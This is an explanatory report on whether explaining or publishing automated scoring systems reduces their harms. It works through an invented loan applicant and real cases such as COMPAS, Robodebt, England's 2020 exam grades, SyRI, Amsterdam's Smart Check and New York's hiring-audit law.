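# Whether explaining automated scoring decisions addresses the harms they cause

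## Automated scores, the harms they cause and the case for explaining them

An automated scoring decision is a decision about a person based on a score, which is a number that a computer calculates from facts about that person to predict something about them. A bank may use a score to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a court may use one to predict whether a prisoner will be arrested again after release. Employers, schools and welfare agencies use scores too, and the practice is still spreading. Banks now let AI tools score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules to match, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). In this report, the decision-maker is the organisation that uses the score and is accountable for the result, and the person scored is the individual the decision is about.

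These decisions can do harm, and a common response is to make the decision-maker explain them. From 1 January 2027, for example, Colorado banks must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers the data behind a refusal and give them a way to correct inaccuracies (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). But these decisions can go wrong in quite different ways, and whether an explanation helps depends on what went wrong.

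### From facts to a decision

Maya, an invented applicant, asks a bank for a loan. The bank collects three facts about her: her yearly income (€30,000), her debt ratio, meaning the share of her income that goes to existing debts (40%), and the time she has lived at her address (2 years). A model, which is simply a rule for turning facts into a number, then produces the score. This bank's model is a scorecard. It starts every applicant at 300 points, adds 4 for each €1,000 of yearly income, takes off 2 for each percentage point of debt ratio and adds 10 for each year at the address:

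300 + (4 × 30) − (2 × 40) + (10 × 2) = 300 + 120 − 80 + 20 = 360

The bank lends to applicants who reach a cut-off of 400. Maya is 40 points short, so the bank refuses her.

People at the bank made a choice at every step. They picked these three facts out of the many they could have collected. They set the weights, typically by fitting the model to records of past borrowers, so that those who repaid tend to score higher than those who did not. They also set the cut-off, which is a policy rather than a prediction and depends on how much the bank loses when a borrower defaults, how much it earns when a borrower pays, and how much risk it is willing to carry. With a cut-off of 350, Maya would have the loan on the same score. So the question of why the bank refused Maya has at least two answers, one explaining her score of 360 and one explaining the cut-off of 400, and a bank can give the first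 while withholding the second.

### Seven harms

Maya's case, with small changes, can illustrate seven separate harms:

- Wrong data about the person: the bank's file has her debt ratio as 40% when it is really 15%, which would give her 410 points and the loan.
- A wrong prediction from correct data: every entry is right, the model predicts default, and Maya would in fact have repaid.
- A score that measures the wrong thing: the bank wants to know who will repay, but it fitted the model to records of who paid late, and people like Maya pay late and in full.
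- Discrimination: recent immigrants have few years at any address, so the scorecard marks them down whatever their ability to repay.
- Arbitrariness: a second scorecard, equally accurate across all applicants, starts at 250, adds 6 per €1,000 of income, takes off 1 per percentage point of debt ratio and adds the same 10 per year, which puts Maya at 410.
- No way to plan or improve: the bank tells Maya only that her score was too low, so she doesn't know whether to pay off debt, wait or give up.
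- A policy that is itself unjustified: the scorecard works exactly as the bank intended, and the bank still has no good reason to penalise people for having moved house.

Wrong data is the most mundane of these and probably more common than it sounds. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that US courts use in parole and bail decisions, needs more than 130 facts per person. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that if people mistype 1% of those facts, more than half of the questionnaires will contain at least one error. (If the errors are independent, the share is about 73%, compared with about 3% for Maya's three facts.) The 1% is an assumption, but Rudin also cites evidence that typing errors have sometimes determined who got bail.

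A prediction can be wrong even when the borrower's file is accurate and there is no mistake to find. Suppose that 85 of every 100 borrowers who score around 360 repay. A bank that refuses all 100 turns away 85 people who would have repaid. Better data or a better model might separate some of the 85 from the other 15, but no model can separate them completely.

The outcome recorded in the COMPAS data is arrest, which is not the same as committing a crime. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) addresses gaps of this sort. It borrows the concept of validity from the social sciences, where it concerns whether a measure captures what its users take it to capture, and argues that the way a team formulates a prediction task can undermine the case for using the tool at all. So a score that measures the wrong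 thing can also make a policy unjustified. But people can still object to the use of a score that measures exactly what the decision-maker wanted.

Discrimination often works through proxies, which are facts that stand in for other facts. Years at an address, for example, can stand in for immigrant status even if no one at the bank intended it. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in the same way and make lending unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). In a well-known hiring case, Amazon found through its own tests that a tool it had built to screen CVs systematically disadvantaged women. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) opens its argument for more disclosure with this case.

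Arbitrariness is perhaps the least familiar of these harms. Equally accurate models can give the same person different decisions, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. This can happen because accuracy measures how many decisions are right, regardless of which ones. Two models can each be right about 80 applicants in 100 but wrong about a different 20. Rudin compares COMPAS with a model of three short rules that uses only age and number of past crimes. The two models are very different but predict re-arrest equally well, though equal accuracy alone doesn't establish how many defendants they would treat differently. Someone who would have received a better decision from an equally accurate model loses out because of which model was chosen, even though accuracy gave no reason to prefer it.

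US credit law directly addresses the harm of not knowing how to improve. A lender that refuses an applicant must state specific reasons, and under Regulation B, which implements the law, the lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, set out both rules in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), its guidance for lenders that use complex algorithms.

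A lender can explain a decision well without justifying the policy behind it. An explanation tells someone why a particular score or decision came out as it did, while a justification gives reasons why it is acceptable to use the scoring system, or a particular rule, at all. Maya's bank can fully explain her 360 without justifying its use of her address. In 2008, US authorities alleged that a credit card company had cut customers' limits partly because they shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023) later used this kind of case as an example. Under that guidance, a lender that acts on shopping habits would likely have to name details such as the type of shop, because "purchasing history" is too vague. But the guidance leaves open whether a lender may use such details in the first place, which would need a justification.

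### Why people cannot see the reasons

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that the person affected often cannot know how a system reached its output, and this opacity makes bias in the system worse. Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the way learned models operate at scale.

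Secrecy is the simplest reason a score goes unexplained. Maya's bank could fit its scorecard on a postcard but chooses not to publish it. Decision-makers usually argue that people would game a rule they knew and that competitors would copy it. New York City assigns pupils to schools by a combination of priority rules and random numbers, and does not disclose the process to parents. Cofone and Strandburg report that school officials defend this secrecy on both grounds, as lenders do for scores, although the lottery does not predict anything about the pupils. Cofone and Strandburg accept that either concern can be real, but they object that secrecy also shields the decision-maker's own choices from scrutiny, so nobody should take its word for how much secrecy it needs.

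If the bank published its program code but Maya could not read code, the obstacle would be technical illiteracy. Nothing would be hidden, but she would not understand the program without help, for example from a friend who writes software.

Such a friend could not help much with complexity. Suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with a model that combines thousands of facts, where the effect of each depends on many of the others. The engineers who built it can inspect every number in it and still be unable to explain in ordinary terms why Maya got 360. Burrell described this problem as a "mismatch" between mathematical optimisation over very many variables and reasoning on a human scale, and *Data over dialogue* (2025) takes up the passage in discussing medical AI.

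The sources are worth separating because different forms of opacity need different remedies, a principle that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes from Burrell and extends to AI governance. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* argues that systems able to produce explanations can help with both illiteracy and complexity, while secrecy is harder to solve and in some cases people may not want it solved. This seems roughly right, but it treats complexity as fixed. Decision-makers choose their models, as Cofone and Strandburg stress, so they control how much complexity there is to explain. They can also disclose useful things about a model that nobody fully understands, such as its objective and the data behind it.

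### Disclosure, readable models and explanations made afterwards

People use the word "transparency" for at least three different things that Maya's bank could offer.

It could disclose how the scoring system as a whole works, including who built it, which records it learned from, how often it is wrong and for whom. This is transparency in the strict sense. It need not mention Maya, but it can reveal what an explanation of one person's score would probably leave out. COMPAS, for example, does not factor in how serious the current crime is. The judge is supposed to combine the score with the seriousness of the crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. An explanation of what raised a defendant's score would be unlikely to mention a fact the model never used, but a public list of the model's inputs would show that it was missing.

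Alternatively, the bank could use a model simple enough for people to read, such as Maya's scorecard. Anyone who has the scorecard can recompute her score of 360 by hand and see what each fact contributed, so it needs no separate explanation. Researchers call such models interpretable, though a bank can still keep one secret.

The remaining option is to keep a complex model and use a second method to explain its decisions afterwards. The explanation may be a feature attribution, which divides the score among the facts fed into the model, or a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Either kind may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not identify what drove the model's output, a risk that a readable model avoids. Say the bank explains its complex model with the rule "we refuse people who rent". If renters move often and the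 model penalises frequent moves, the rule could match nearly all of the model's decisions even though the model contains no information about renting. If Maya then bought a flat to improve her score, moving into it could lower the score instead.

For this reason, Rudin argues that decision-makers in high-stakes settings should use readable models instead of explaining complex ones. An explanation that approximates a complex model and agrees with it 90% of the time misdescribes it in the other 10% of cases, and the reader can't tell which ones. An approximation that always agreed with the model could replace it.

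One objection to interpretable models is that complex models predict better, and a bank that gives up accuracy makes more wrong predictions, which is also a harm. Rudin answers that the difference in accuracy is often insignificant for structured data with meaningful entries, such as the data in loan applications. Besides the three-rule match for COMPAS, Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset and being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data. Cofone and Strandburg regard the trade-off between performance and explainability as well documented, but add that the loss may often be small. The evidence favours Rudin for scorecards like Maya's. It is weaker for images, where Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains, and may be somewhere in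 between for lenders that feed raw text or years of bank transactions into their models.

### The case for explanation in four premises

The argument that explanations reduce the harms of scoring is easier to test with its premises written out:

1. The harms persist because the people affected cannot see why they got the scores they did.
2. An explanation tells them.
3. They are then able, and allowed, to act on what they learn.
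4. Their acting removes the harm.

If all four hold for a given harm, a duty to explain will deal with that harm. The CFPB's 2022 guidance gives a short version of most of this argument, saying that applicants who know the specific reasons for a refusal can take steps to improve their credit status, or have a mistake corrected if the lender relied on incorrect information. The CFPB withdrew the guidance in May 2025, along with 66 other documents. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from America's Credit Unions, describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the withdrawal notice did not question the documents' contents. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it did not depend on the guidance.

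The same guidance gives a further purpose for explanations, which is to deter discrimination. A federal appeals court reasoned that lenders who know they must explain their refusals will be less inclined to discriminate. This can be true even if no applicant ever acts on an explanation, but only if somebody could recognise discrimination from the reasons a lender gives.

Errors and bias provide the best support for the premise that harms persist because people can't see the reasons. Cofone and Strandburg argue that when a decision-maker keeps an inaccurate system secret, the people it affects lose the chance to notice the problem and complain, and that the burden of the errors often falls on marginalised groups. They seem clearly right that secrecy takes away this chance. The later premises deal with how many people would use it.

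Whether an explanation tells people why depends partly on what they take an explanation to be. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) complained that designers of explanation systems mostly relied on their own intuitions about this, and drew on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science instead. Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, surveyed more than 250 publications and presented a smaller subset, chosen for currency and relevance, with an emphasis on everyday explanations of particular events. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the survey two years later, as Miller (2019). It has four main findings. People ask why one thing happened rather than an alternative, which Miller calls the foil. They expect one or two causes out of a great many, and cognitive biases influence which ones they select. They find statistics unsatisfying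 without a cause. And they explain things to each other in conversation, allowing for what the listener already knows. The survey is one researcher's selection, and much of the evidence concerns how people explain human behaviour or simple physical events, so applying it to loan scores takes a further step. Some designers take that step, and *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) uses the survey as a guideline for its explanations. Tests of the advice have had mixed results. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which concerns software that acts on programmed beliefs and goals, found that explanations built around a foil were significantly shorter. It also cites an earlier study of self-driving vehicles in which such explanations brought no significant gain in understanding, though participants got significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

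The premise about acting covers two abilities. Recourse is the ability to change one's circumstances and get a better decision next time, as when Maya pays off a loan and applies again. Contestability is the ability to get a past decision reviewed or overturned because it was wrong, as when Maya shows the bank that her debt ratio was 15% all along. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), EU law now requires an explanation to be sufficient for the person to check and contest the result. But an explanation alone provides neither ability. Recourse also takes money and time, and contesting a decision requires someone at the bank with the authority to change it. *ACT* (2025), which presents a method for building readable decision trees with a language model, recommends the trees for their transparency and contestability, but adds that these work in practice only where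 institutions provide meaningful avenues for recourse.

Losses at each step compound. A bank might refuse 100 applicants because of errors in their files. If 80 of them receive an explanation that points to the error, half of those complain, and the bank corrects its decision in half of those cases, only 20 of the 100 get the right decision. The figures are invented, but the pattern is general, so a duty to explain can look reasonable at every step and still leave most of the harm in place.

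How well the premises fit also varies greatly from harm to harm. If the bank has Maya's debt ratio wrong, all four are plausible, because she can see the 40%, send in her statements and have the bank rescore her at 410. If the harm is that an equally accurate scorecard would have accepted her, even a perfectly faithful explanation of her 360 doesn't help, because the other scorecard played no part in producing that score. If the harm is the policy of penalising people who have moved house, the argument fails at its first premise, because Maya may know exactly how many points she lost for her address and the bank can still go on applying the rule.

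## Publishing how a scoring system works

Maya's bank could publish its whole scorecard instead of explaining individual refusals. That would be transparency in the strict sense, though transparency can also be partial. The bank could publish the weights and the cut-off but not how many good borrowers the cut-off excludes, or it could publish its error rates but not the weights. It could also disclose everything to a regulator or a court and nothing to the public.

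In principle, publishing a scoring rule helps with harms that come from the rule itself. Anyone who reads Maya's scorecard can see how many points it gives for years at an address and ask the bank to justify them. Publication would help less if the bank had recorded her debt ratio wrongly, because that mistake would be in her file, not on the scorecard. How much publication helps in practice depends on who reads the rule and what they can do about it.

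### Australia's averaging rule

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to identify and bill people it had supposedly overpaid in welfare benefits. The system calculated debts rather than making predictions, so its output was not a score in the usual sense. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, considers it a stretch even to call it automated decision-making. But it is a good test of transparency because nobody can blame complexity for what went wrong. The system took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared this average with the income the person had declared for each fortnight.

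For example, a casual worker might earn A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and claim benefits only when she has no work. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including those in which she earned nothing. If her benefit is A$500 a fortnight and an income of A$1,000 would reduce it to zero (both figures are invented), the system calculates an overpayment of 13 × A$500 = A$6,500, although she was entitled to every payment. The average is also A$1,000 too low for the fortnights when she worked, but she claimed nothing then, so the two errors don't cancel out.

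Richard Glenn, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, described the averaging publicly in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), more than two and a half years before the scheme ended. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies. Many people who complained had not realised that the system would average their income unless they entered their pay for each fortnight. Glenn recommended that the welfare department explain this more clearly. The report also describes a 10% recovery fee, which the system at first added automatically when people did not respond. The fee would have raised the worker's bill from A$6,500 to A$7,150.

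For Glenn's report, the Ombudsman's office examined the system's business rules and, surprisingly, concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. Glenn acknowledged that averaging overstated some debts, but treated this mainly as a problem of incomplete information, to be solved by making it easier for people to respond. So an expert body with access to the rules did not identify the averaging as a reason to stop the system. Other readers recognized the problem, including Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, who warned about the averaging in 2017 and remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

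Robodebt was never fully transparent. Carney notes that by March 2018 every interested Australian knew that it used a crude form of automation, but that details of the method remained secret. When people won at the first level of the appeals tribunal, the government did not appeal, which kept the rulings from becoming widely known. Fuller disclosure might therefore have ended the scheme sooner.

But knowing about the averaging would not have been enough for the casual worker to correct the debt. She also needed proof of what she had earned in each fortnight, sometimes from several years earlier. The department had previously used its legal powers to get these records from employers. Under the new system it stopped, and the people it was billing had to get the records themselves. This was a large part of the saving. Staff had investigated about 20,000 cases a year by hand, and the department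 expected around 783,000 interventions in 2016–17.

Very few people reached an independent review. Carney puts the scheme's total at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and calculates that about one debt in 2,000 reached the external tribunal, which would be roughly 400. Nobody knows how many people asked the department for a review, so more than 400 may have complained. Even so, this record is far worse than that of the invented bank, which corrected 20 out of 100 wrong refusals.

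The courts ended the scheme on a point of law. Deanna Amato, a recipient, challenged her debt, and in November 2019 the Federal Court of Australia found it unlawful. A class action followed. When the court approved the first settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge recorded the government's admission that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging. By the court's count, the government had demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation.

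Robodebt's end depended on a point of Australian law that had little to do with how wrong the debts were. Carney doubts that, without a change of government, the accountability system of the time would have stopped a scheme that was legal but otherwise identical.

### England's exam grades

The model England used to grade students in 2020 came closer to full disclosure and was abandoned much sooner. The government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic, so Ofqual, the exam regulator, calculated grades with a statistical model. For A-levels, which largely determine university places, Ofqual consulted on the general approach in the spring and published the method in a report of more than 300 pages on results day, 13 August.

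For each subject, schools sent in the grade they expected each pupil to get and a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest. For larger groups, the model used the ranking but not the expected grades. It calculated how many pupils at the school should get each grade, based on the school's results in the previous three years and adjusted for how this year's pupils had done in earlier exams. It then assigned the grades in order of rank.

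Suppose a school's record allows 2 A grades in a chemistry class of 20. The pupil in third place gets a B, even if her teacher expected an A and she would have earned one in the exam. Her work that year could move her up the ranking at another pupil's expense, but it could not change the number of As available. In groups of five or fewer, pupils received the grades their teachers had expected, which tended to favour private schools because they teach more small classes.

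About 39% of A-level grades came out lower than teachers had expected. Pupils protested outside the Department for Education in London, and on 17 August, four days after results day, the government let pupils keep the higher of the calculated grade and the teacher's grade.

Ofqual could have given the chemistry pupil a complete and faithful explanation in one sentence, that her school ranked her third and its record allowed two As. She would have understood it, and it would have made her angrier, because she objected to a rule that graded her partly on the results of earlier pupils at her school. No explanation of her grade could have answered that objection, but an accurate account of the rule gave her, her teachers and the newspapers something specific to attack.

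How much publication contributed to the reversal is unclear. Pupils who had lost university places would probably have protested anyway, and they could compare their grades with what their teachers had expected. Ofqual also published the full method on the same day as the grades, too late to prevent any harm. The Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual two independent experts in the spring, but they would not accept the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted. Earlier scrutiny might have led to a better model. Protest instead ended the use of the model and led to much more generous grades than in previous years, which Ofqual had built the model to avoid.

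The difference from Robodebt probably has more to do with the people affected than with how much was disclosed. The pupils got their grades on the same morning and had schools and parents to support them. Robodebt sent people separate letters, over several years, about old earnings. The judge in the class action described many recipients as vulnerable and poorly equipped to understand or challenge the debts.

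### A secret model and an open one

A Dutch court treated the secrecy of SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") as a legal defect in itself. The system linked files from tax offices, benefit agencies and other public bodies to identify people who might be committing fraud. The legislation allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including data on work, housing and property. If the analysis indicated a higher risk, the government could issue a risk report on someone and keep it for two years without having to tell them. The government did not disclose the model or its risk indicators, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour if it did.

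Several civil society organisations and two columnists sued the state over the SyRI legislation, and a trade union federation joined them. The Hague District Court ruled in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life. The state told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree to compare existing records, but the court said it could not assess this because the state had not given it the model or any other information it could verify.

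During the case the state did reveal the general form of the model. Each risk indicator carried points, with more points for less likely indicators, and a score below a cut-off produced no hit. This is similar to Maya's scorecard, but the state did not reveal the weights or most of the facts the model used. The judges still found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report. They also could not rule out discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and without knowing the indicators, the judges could not tell whether the safeguards were enough to stop the model from picking people out for being poor or having an immigrant background.

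The ruling stripped the SyRI legislation of its legal force, a strong result for people who had never seen the model. But the judges accepted that fighting fraud was a sufficiently compelling aim, and they did not find that SyRI had flagged the wrong people. Besides the secrecy, they objected to how much data the system could combine and for what purposes. They also left open whether other legal safeguards could make up for a lack of insight into the model. Publishing the model would have answered one of their main objections without reducing any harm it caused.

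Amsterdam tried to build a model that was both open and fair. Its Smart Check system screened welfare applications and recommended which ones staff should investigate. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch public algorithm register, the system used 15 data points about housing, income, assets and past benefits. The entry also states that staff can see which data led to each flag. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* identifies the model as an "explainable boosting machine". This type of model adds up a separate contribution from each data point, much as a scorecard does, but each contribution can follow a curve as the data point's value changes.

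The city published its impact assessments and tested the model for bias. An early version treated groups unequally, so the city revised it and piloted it on real applications from April to July 2023. Some bias remained in the pilot, including bias against women, and the city abandoned the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The Digital Speaker reports that the early version was biased against migrants and men, and the later one against Dutch nationals and women. In the main article, *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, Guo and Geiger (2025) ask whether such programs can ever be fair.

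Amsterdam found the remaining problem by looking at the model's results. Even a perfectly readable model doesn't contain enough information to show who will bear its errors. For example, whether Maya's scorecard wrongly refuses more immigrants than other applicants depends on who applies and which of them would have repaid, and neither fact is on the scorecard. Finding out takes an outcome audit, which checks a system's results across many people without explaining individual decisions.

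The city's openness did have some value. It had said in advance that it would use the pilot to decide whether the new method was better for residents, and it appears to have kept its word. After a public records request, it also gave the reporters several versions of the model and data on how the model had assessed real applicants. The city volunteered much less on the register. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as "out of use" but still presents equal treatment and effectiveness as advantages of the model. It omits what the pilot found and why the city stopped, so someone who relied on the register alone would think better of Smart Check than the city did.

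### When employers decide whether to disclose

New York City tried to make private employers disclose how their hiring tools perform. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. According to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144*, these employers must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

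*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 (about 5%) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice. Employers that posted no audit may not have used an automated tool, or may have decided that their tool fell outside the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Employers largely make that decision themselves. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether one of these reasons applies or the employer is ignoring the law.

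The city's enforcement did little to clear this up. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined it in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency in charge had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible violations, by Langley's account. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. Thirty-two companies are too few to estimate compliance citywide, but the findings suggest that employers had little reason to fear getting caught.

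The city has a similar difficulty with its own tools. It publishes an annual list of the algorithms its agencies use, and the March 2026 edition was the longest so far. But the list relies on agencies to report their own algorithms, a weakness that state auditors raised again this year, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

Even with full compliance, job applicants would have learned fairly little. *Null Compliance* points out that the required audits measure only unequal selection rates, and only by race and gender. A rejected candidate would not learn from them how the tool scored her or whether it measured anything relevant to the job. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that it is unrealistic to expect applicants to find or use the audits and notices.

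### Who can use a published method

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people who call for transparency tend to assume that seeing a system leads to understanding it, and that understanding it leads to controlling it. Either step can fail. A large release of documents can bury the important facts, and a description of a system that keeps changing soon goes out of date. Disclosure can also fail to change who holds power, so an organisation may carry on as before even when everyone can see its failings. They recommend examining the people, institutions and software together, instead of only the code.

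Robodebt fits this argument well. The Ombudsman misjudged the rule despite seeing it, and Whiteford understood it but had no power to stop it. The exam grades are a partial counterexample, because people saw the method, understood enough of it and got rid of it within a week. So the argument shows that seeing how a system works isn't enough to control it, but not how often it helps.

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale raise a more practical objection, which they call the "transparency fallacy". Most individuals have too little time, money and expertise to make real use of information rights. They compare this to consent on websites, where people formally have a choice but mostly click through. They mainly dispute the idea that EU rights to an explanation of a decision about oneself would protect people, but the argument applies at least as strongly to a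 300-page technical report. Only one Robodebt debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, which is strong evidence for their argument.

The people with the most to gain from the information are also likely to be the least able to use it. Carney draws on research about "administrative burden", meaning the effort of learning about a public programme, complying with its demands and coping with the stress. This burden tends to fall hardest on people with few resources. For example, a welfare recipient who has to find four-year-old payslips is in a worse position than a bank customer who wants to query a credit limit.

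The usual reply is that individuals don't need to use the information themselves, because journalists, courts and campaigners can use it for them. One person who understands a published rule can in principle help everyone it affects, which is an advantage over explaining decisions one at a time.

Publishing how a scoring system works helps people challenge it in court fairly well, though with long delays. A lawyer who knew that Robodebt averaged income could argue that an average doesn't prove what someone earned in a given fortnight, and that argument eventually ended the scheme for everyone. This took until November 2019, although heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, according to a later public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Courts also need a legal rule that the decision-maker has broken. In the SyRI case, the campaigners had such a rule and won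 without seeing the model, so their success owed more to the right to sue than to any disclosure.

Journalists and campaigners have a weaker record, though they had a large part in the exam reversal. Carney recounts that Australian ministers deflected #NotMyDebt, the social media campaign against Robodebt, and that parliamentary committees lacked the expert advice or the staff to find the legal flaw. The Smart Check investigation, probably the most thorough reporting among these cases, came out almost two years after the city had dropped the system. Researchers in New York could do little more than count the missing documents.

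Even a clear finding against a system may not change it. Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, assigned earnings to payment periods in a way that made some people's benefits fluctuate dramatically. Carney describes how the government refused to alter the system after adverse findings about this, successfully arguing that rebuilding it would cost too much. Australia's welfare department was reasonably quick to suspend debt recovery after a tribunal made a similar finding in 2024, but the Robodebt inquiry had recently made such mistakes politically dangerous.

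The reply seems right that other people can use published information on behalf of those affected, but it seems to overstate how often they will succeed. They succeeded when they could force a decision through a court order or enough political pressure. When they could not, debt notices could keep going out for years after the method became common knowledge.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear path to a review and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also proposed a body with the power to audit automated systems for fairness and technical soundness. In July 2026, the government committed to developing a legal framework for automated decisions. A new disclosure duty takes effect on 10 December 2026, but Carney reads it as requiring organisations to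 disclose only whether they use automated decisions, not how those decisions work. The government has also rejected the commission's proposal to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, so a government could still keep the averaging rule of a future scheme like Robodebt secret by putting it in a cabinet paper.

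## What caused the score and what causes the outcome it predicts

Publishing a rule shows how a system treats everyone, but a person a bank has just refused usually wants to know what happened in her own case. Most accounts of explanation in philosophy and psychology hold that answering her means naming causes. Miller quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that to explain an event is to provide "some information about its causal history". Scores make this harder because she could be asking about the causes of her score or the causes of the outcome it predicts.

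### What made the difference

On the accounts most relevant here, a cause is something that makes a difference. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, defines causes through intervention. Income is a cause of Maya's score if changing her income, and nothing else that affects the score, would change the score. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a formal definition of the causes of a single event, which Miller restates informally as three conditions. The cause and the event must both have happened. The event would not have happened if the cause had been different in some way. And the cause must include nothing irrelevant.

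Each of Maya's three facts meets these conditions. She is 40 points short of the cut-off, so an income of €40,000, a debt ratio of 20% or six years at her address would have got her the loan. The cut-off also meets them, since the bank would have lent to her if it had been 360. Income and debt ratio together do not, because changing either one is enough. But if the bank gave points for at most five years at an address, even the full 50 points would leave Maya at 390, still 10 points short. On this informal version, her short stay would then be a cause of her score but not of her refusal.

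Difference-making is harder to apply when several reasons are each sufficient. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a test case based on US public housing rules. A family applies with assets above the limit and also owns a home suitable to live in. Either fact bars admission. A language model given the rules and the application explained the refusal by the assets alone. The asset rule did apply, but with fewer assets the family would still have been refused because of the home. On the three conditions above, the cause is the two facts together, so the model gave a true reason that did not make the difference by itself.

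Miller's survey found that people want causes more than statistics, and that the most likely explanation isn't always the best one for the listener. If the bank tells Maya that 28 in 100 people with short stays at their address fail to repay, she will want to know why they fail and what that has to do with her. The bank probably can't tell her. It fitted its model to records of who repaid, and from those it can learn which facts go along with repayment, but not which facts cause it. It can give her a true causal statement about the score, that two years at her address earned her 20 points and six would have earned her 60. She may well find this more satisfying than the statistic, which is risky because she could easily take it as a statement about what causes repayment.

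### The model and the world

Each extra year at an address adds 10 points because the bank wrote the scorecard that way. The scorecard doesn't show whether an extra year makes anyone more likely to repay, because that depends on what happens in people's lives.

Suppose a stable job makes people more likely both to stay at one address and to repay, while the length of the stay has no effect of its own. Of borrowers with stable jobs, 90% repay, and of the others, 60% do. Among people with long stays, 80% have stable jobs, so 84% repay (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60). Among people with short stays, only 40% have stable jobs, so 72% repay. (All these figures are invented.) A bank that doesn't know who has a stable job is right to expect more repayment from people with long stays, and its model will give them points. But if Maya stays at her address for four more years and nothing else changes, her score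 rises from 360 to 400 while her chance of repaying stays the same.

Rudin notes that "explanation" in this field means an account of how a model works, not of how the world works. People who miss this can make bad decisions. Suppose Maya is offered a job in another city that pays €2,000 a year more. The raise would add 8 points to her score, plus 5 more for lowering her debt ratio to 37.5%, but she would lose the 20 points for her address by moving, which would bring her down to 353. If she believes that staying put makes her a safer borrower, she might turn down the job, although the extra income would probably help her repay. A loan officer with the same belief might hold recent moves against applicants even when the bank doesn't use the scorecard.

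Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, describe the same mistake in job counselling. Software lists being 56 or older as a reason for rating a jobseeker at high risk of long-term unemployment. This means only that the jobseeker's age raised the model's rating, but a counsellor can easily conclude that age is keeping the person out of work.

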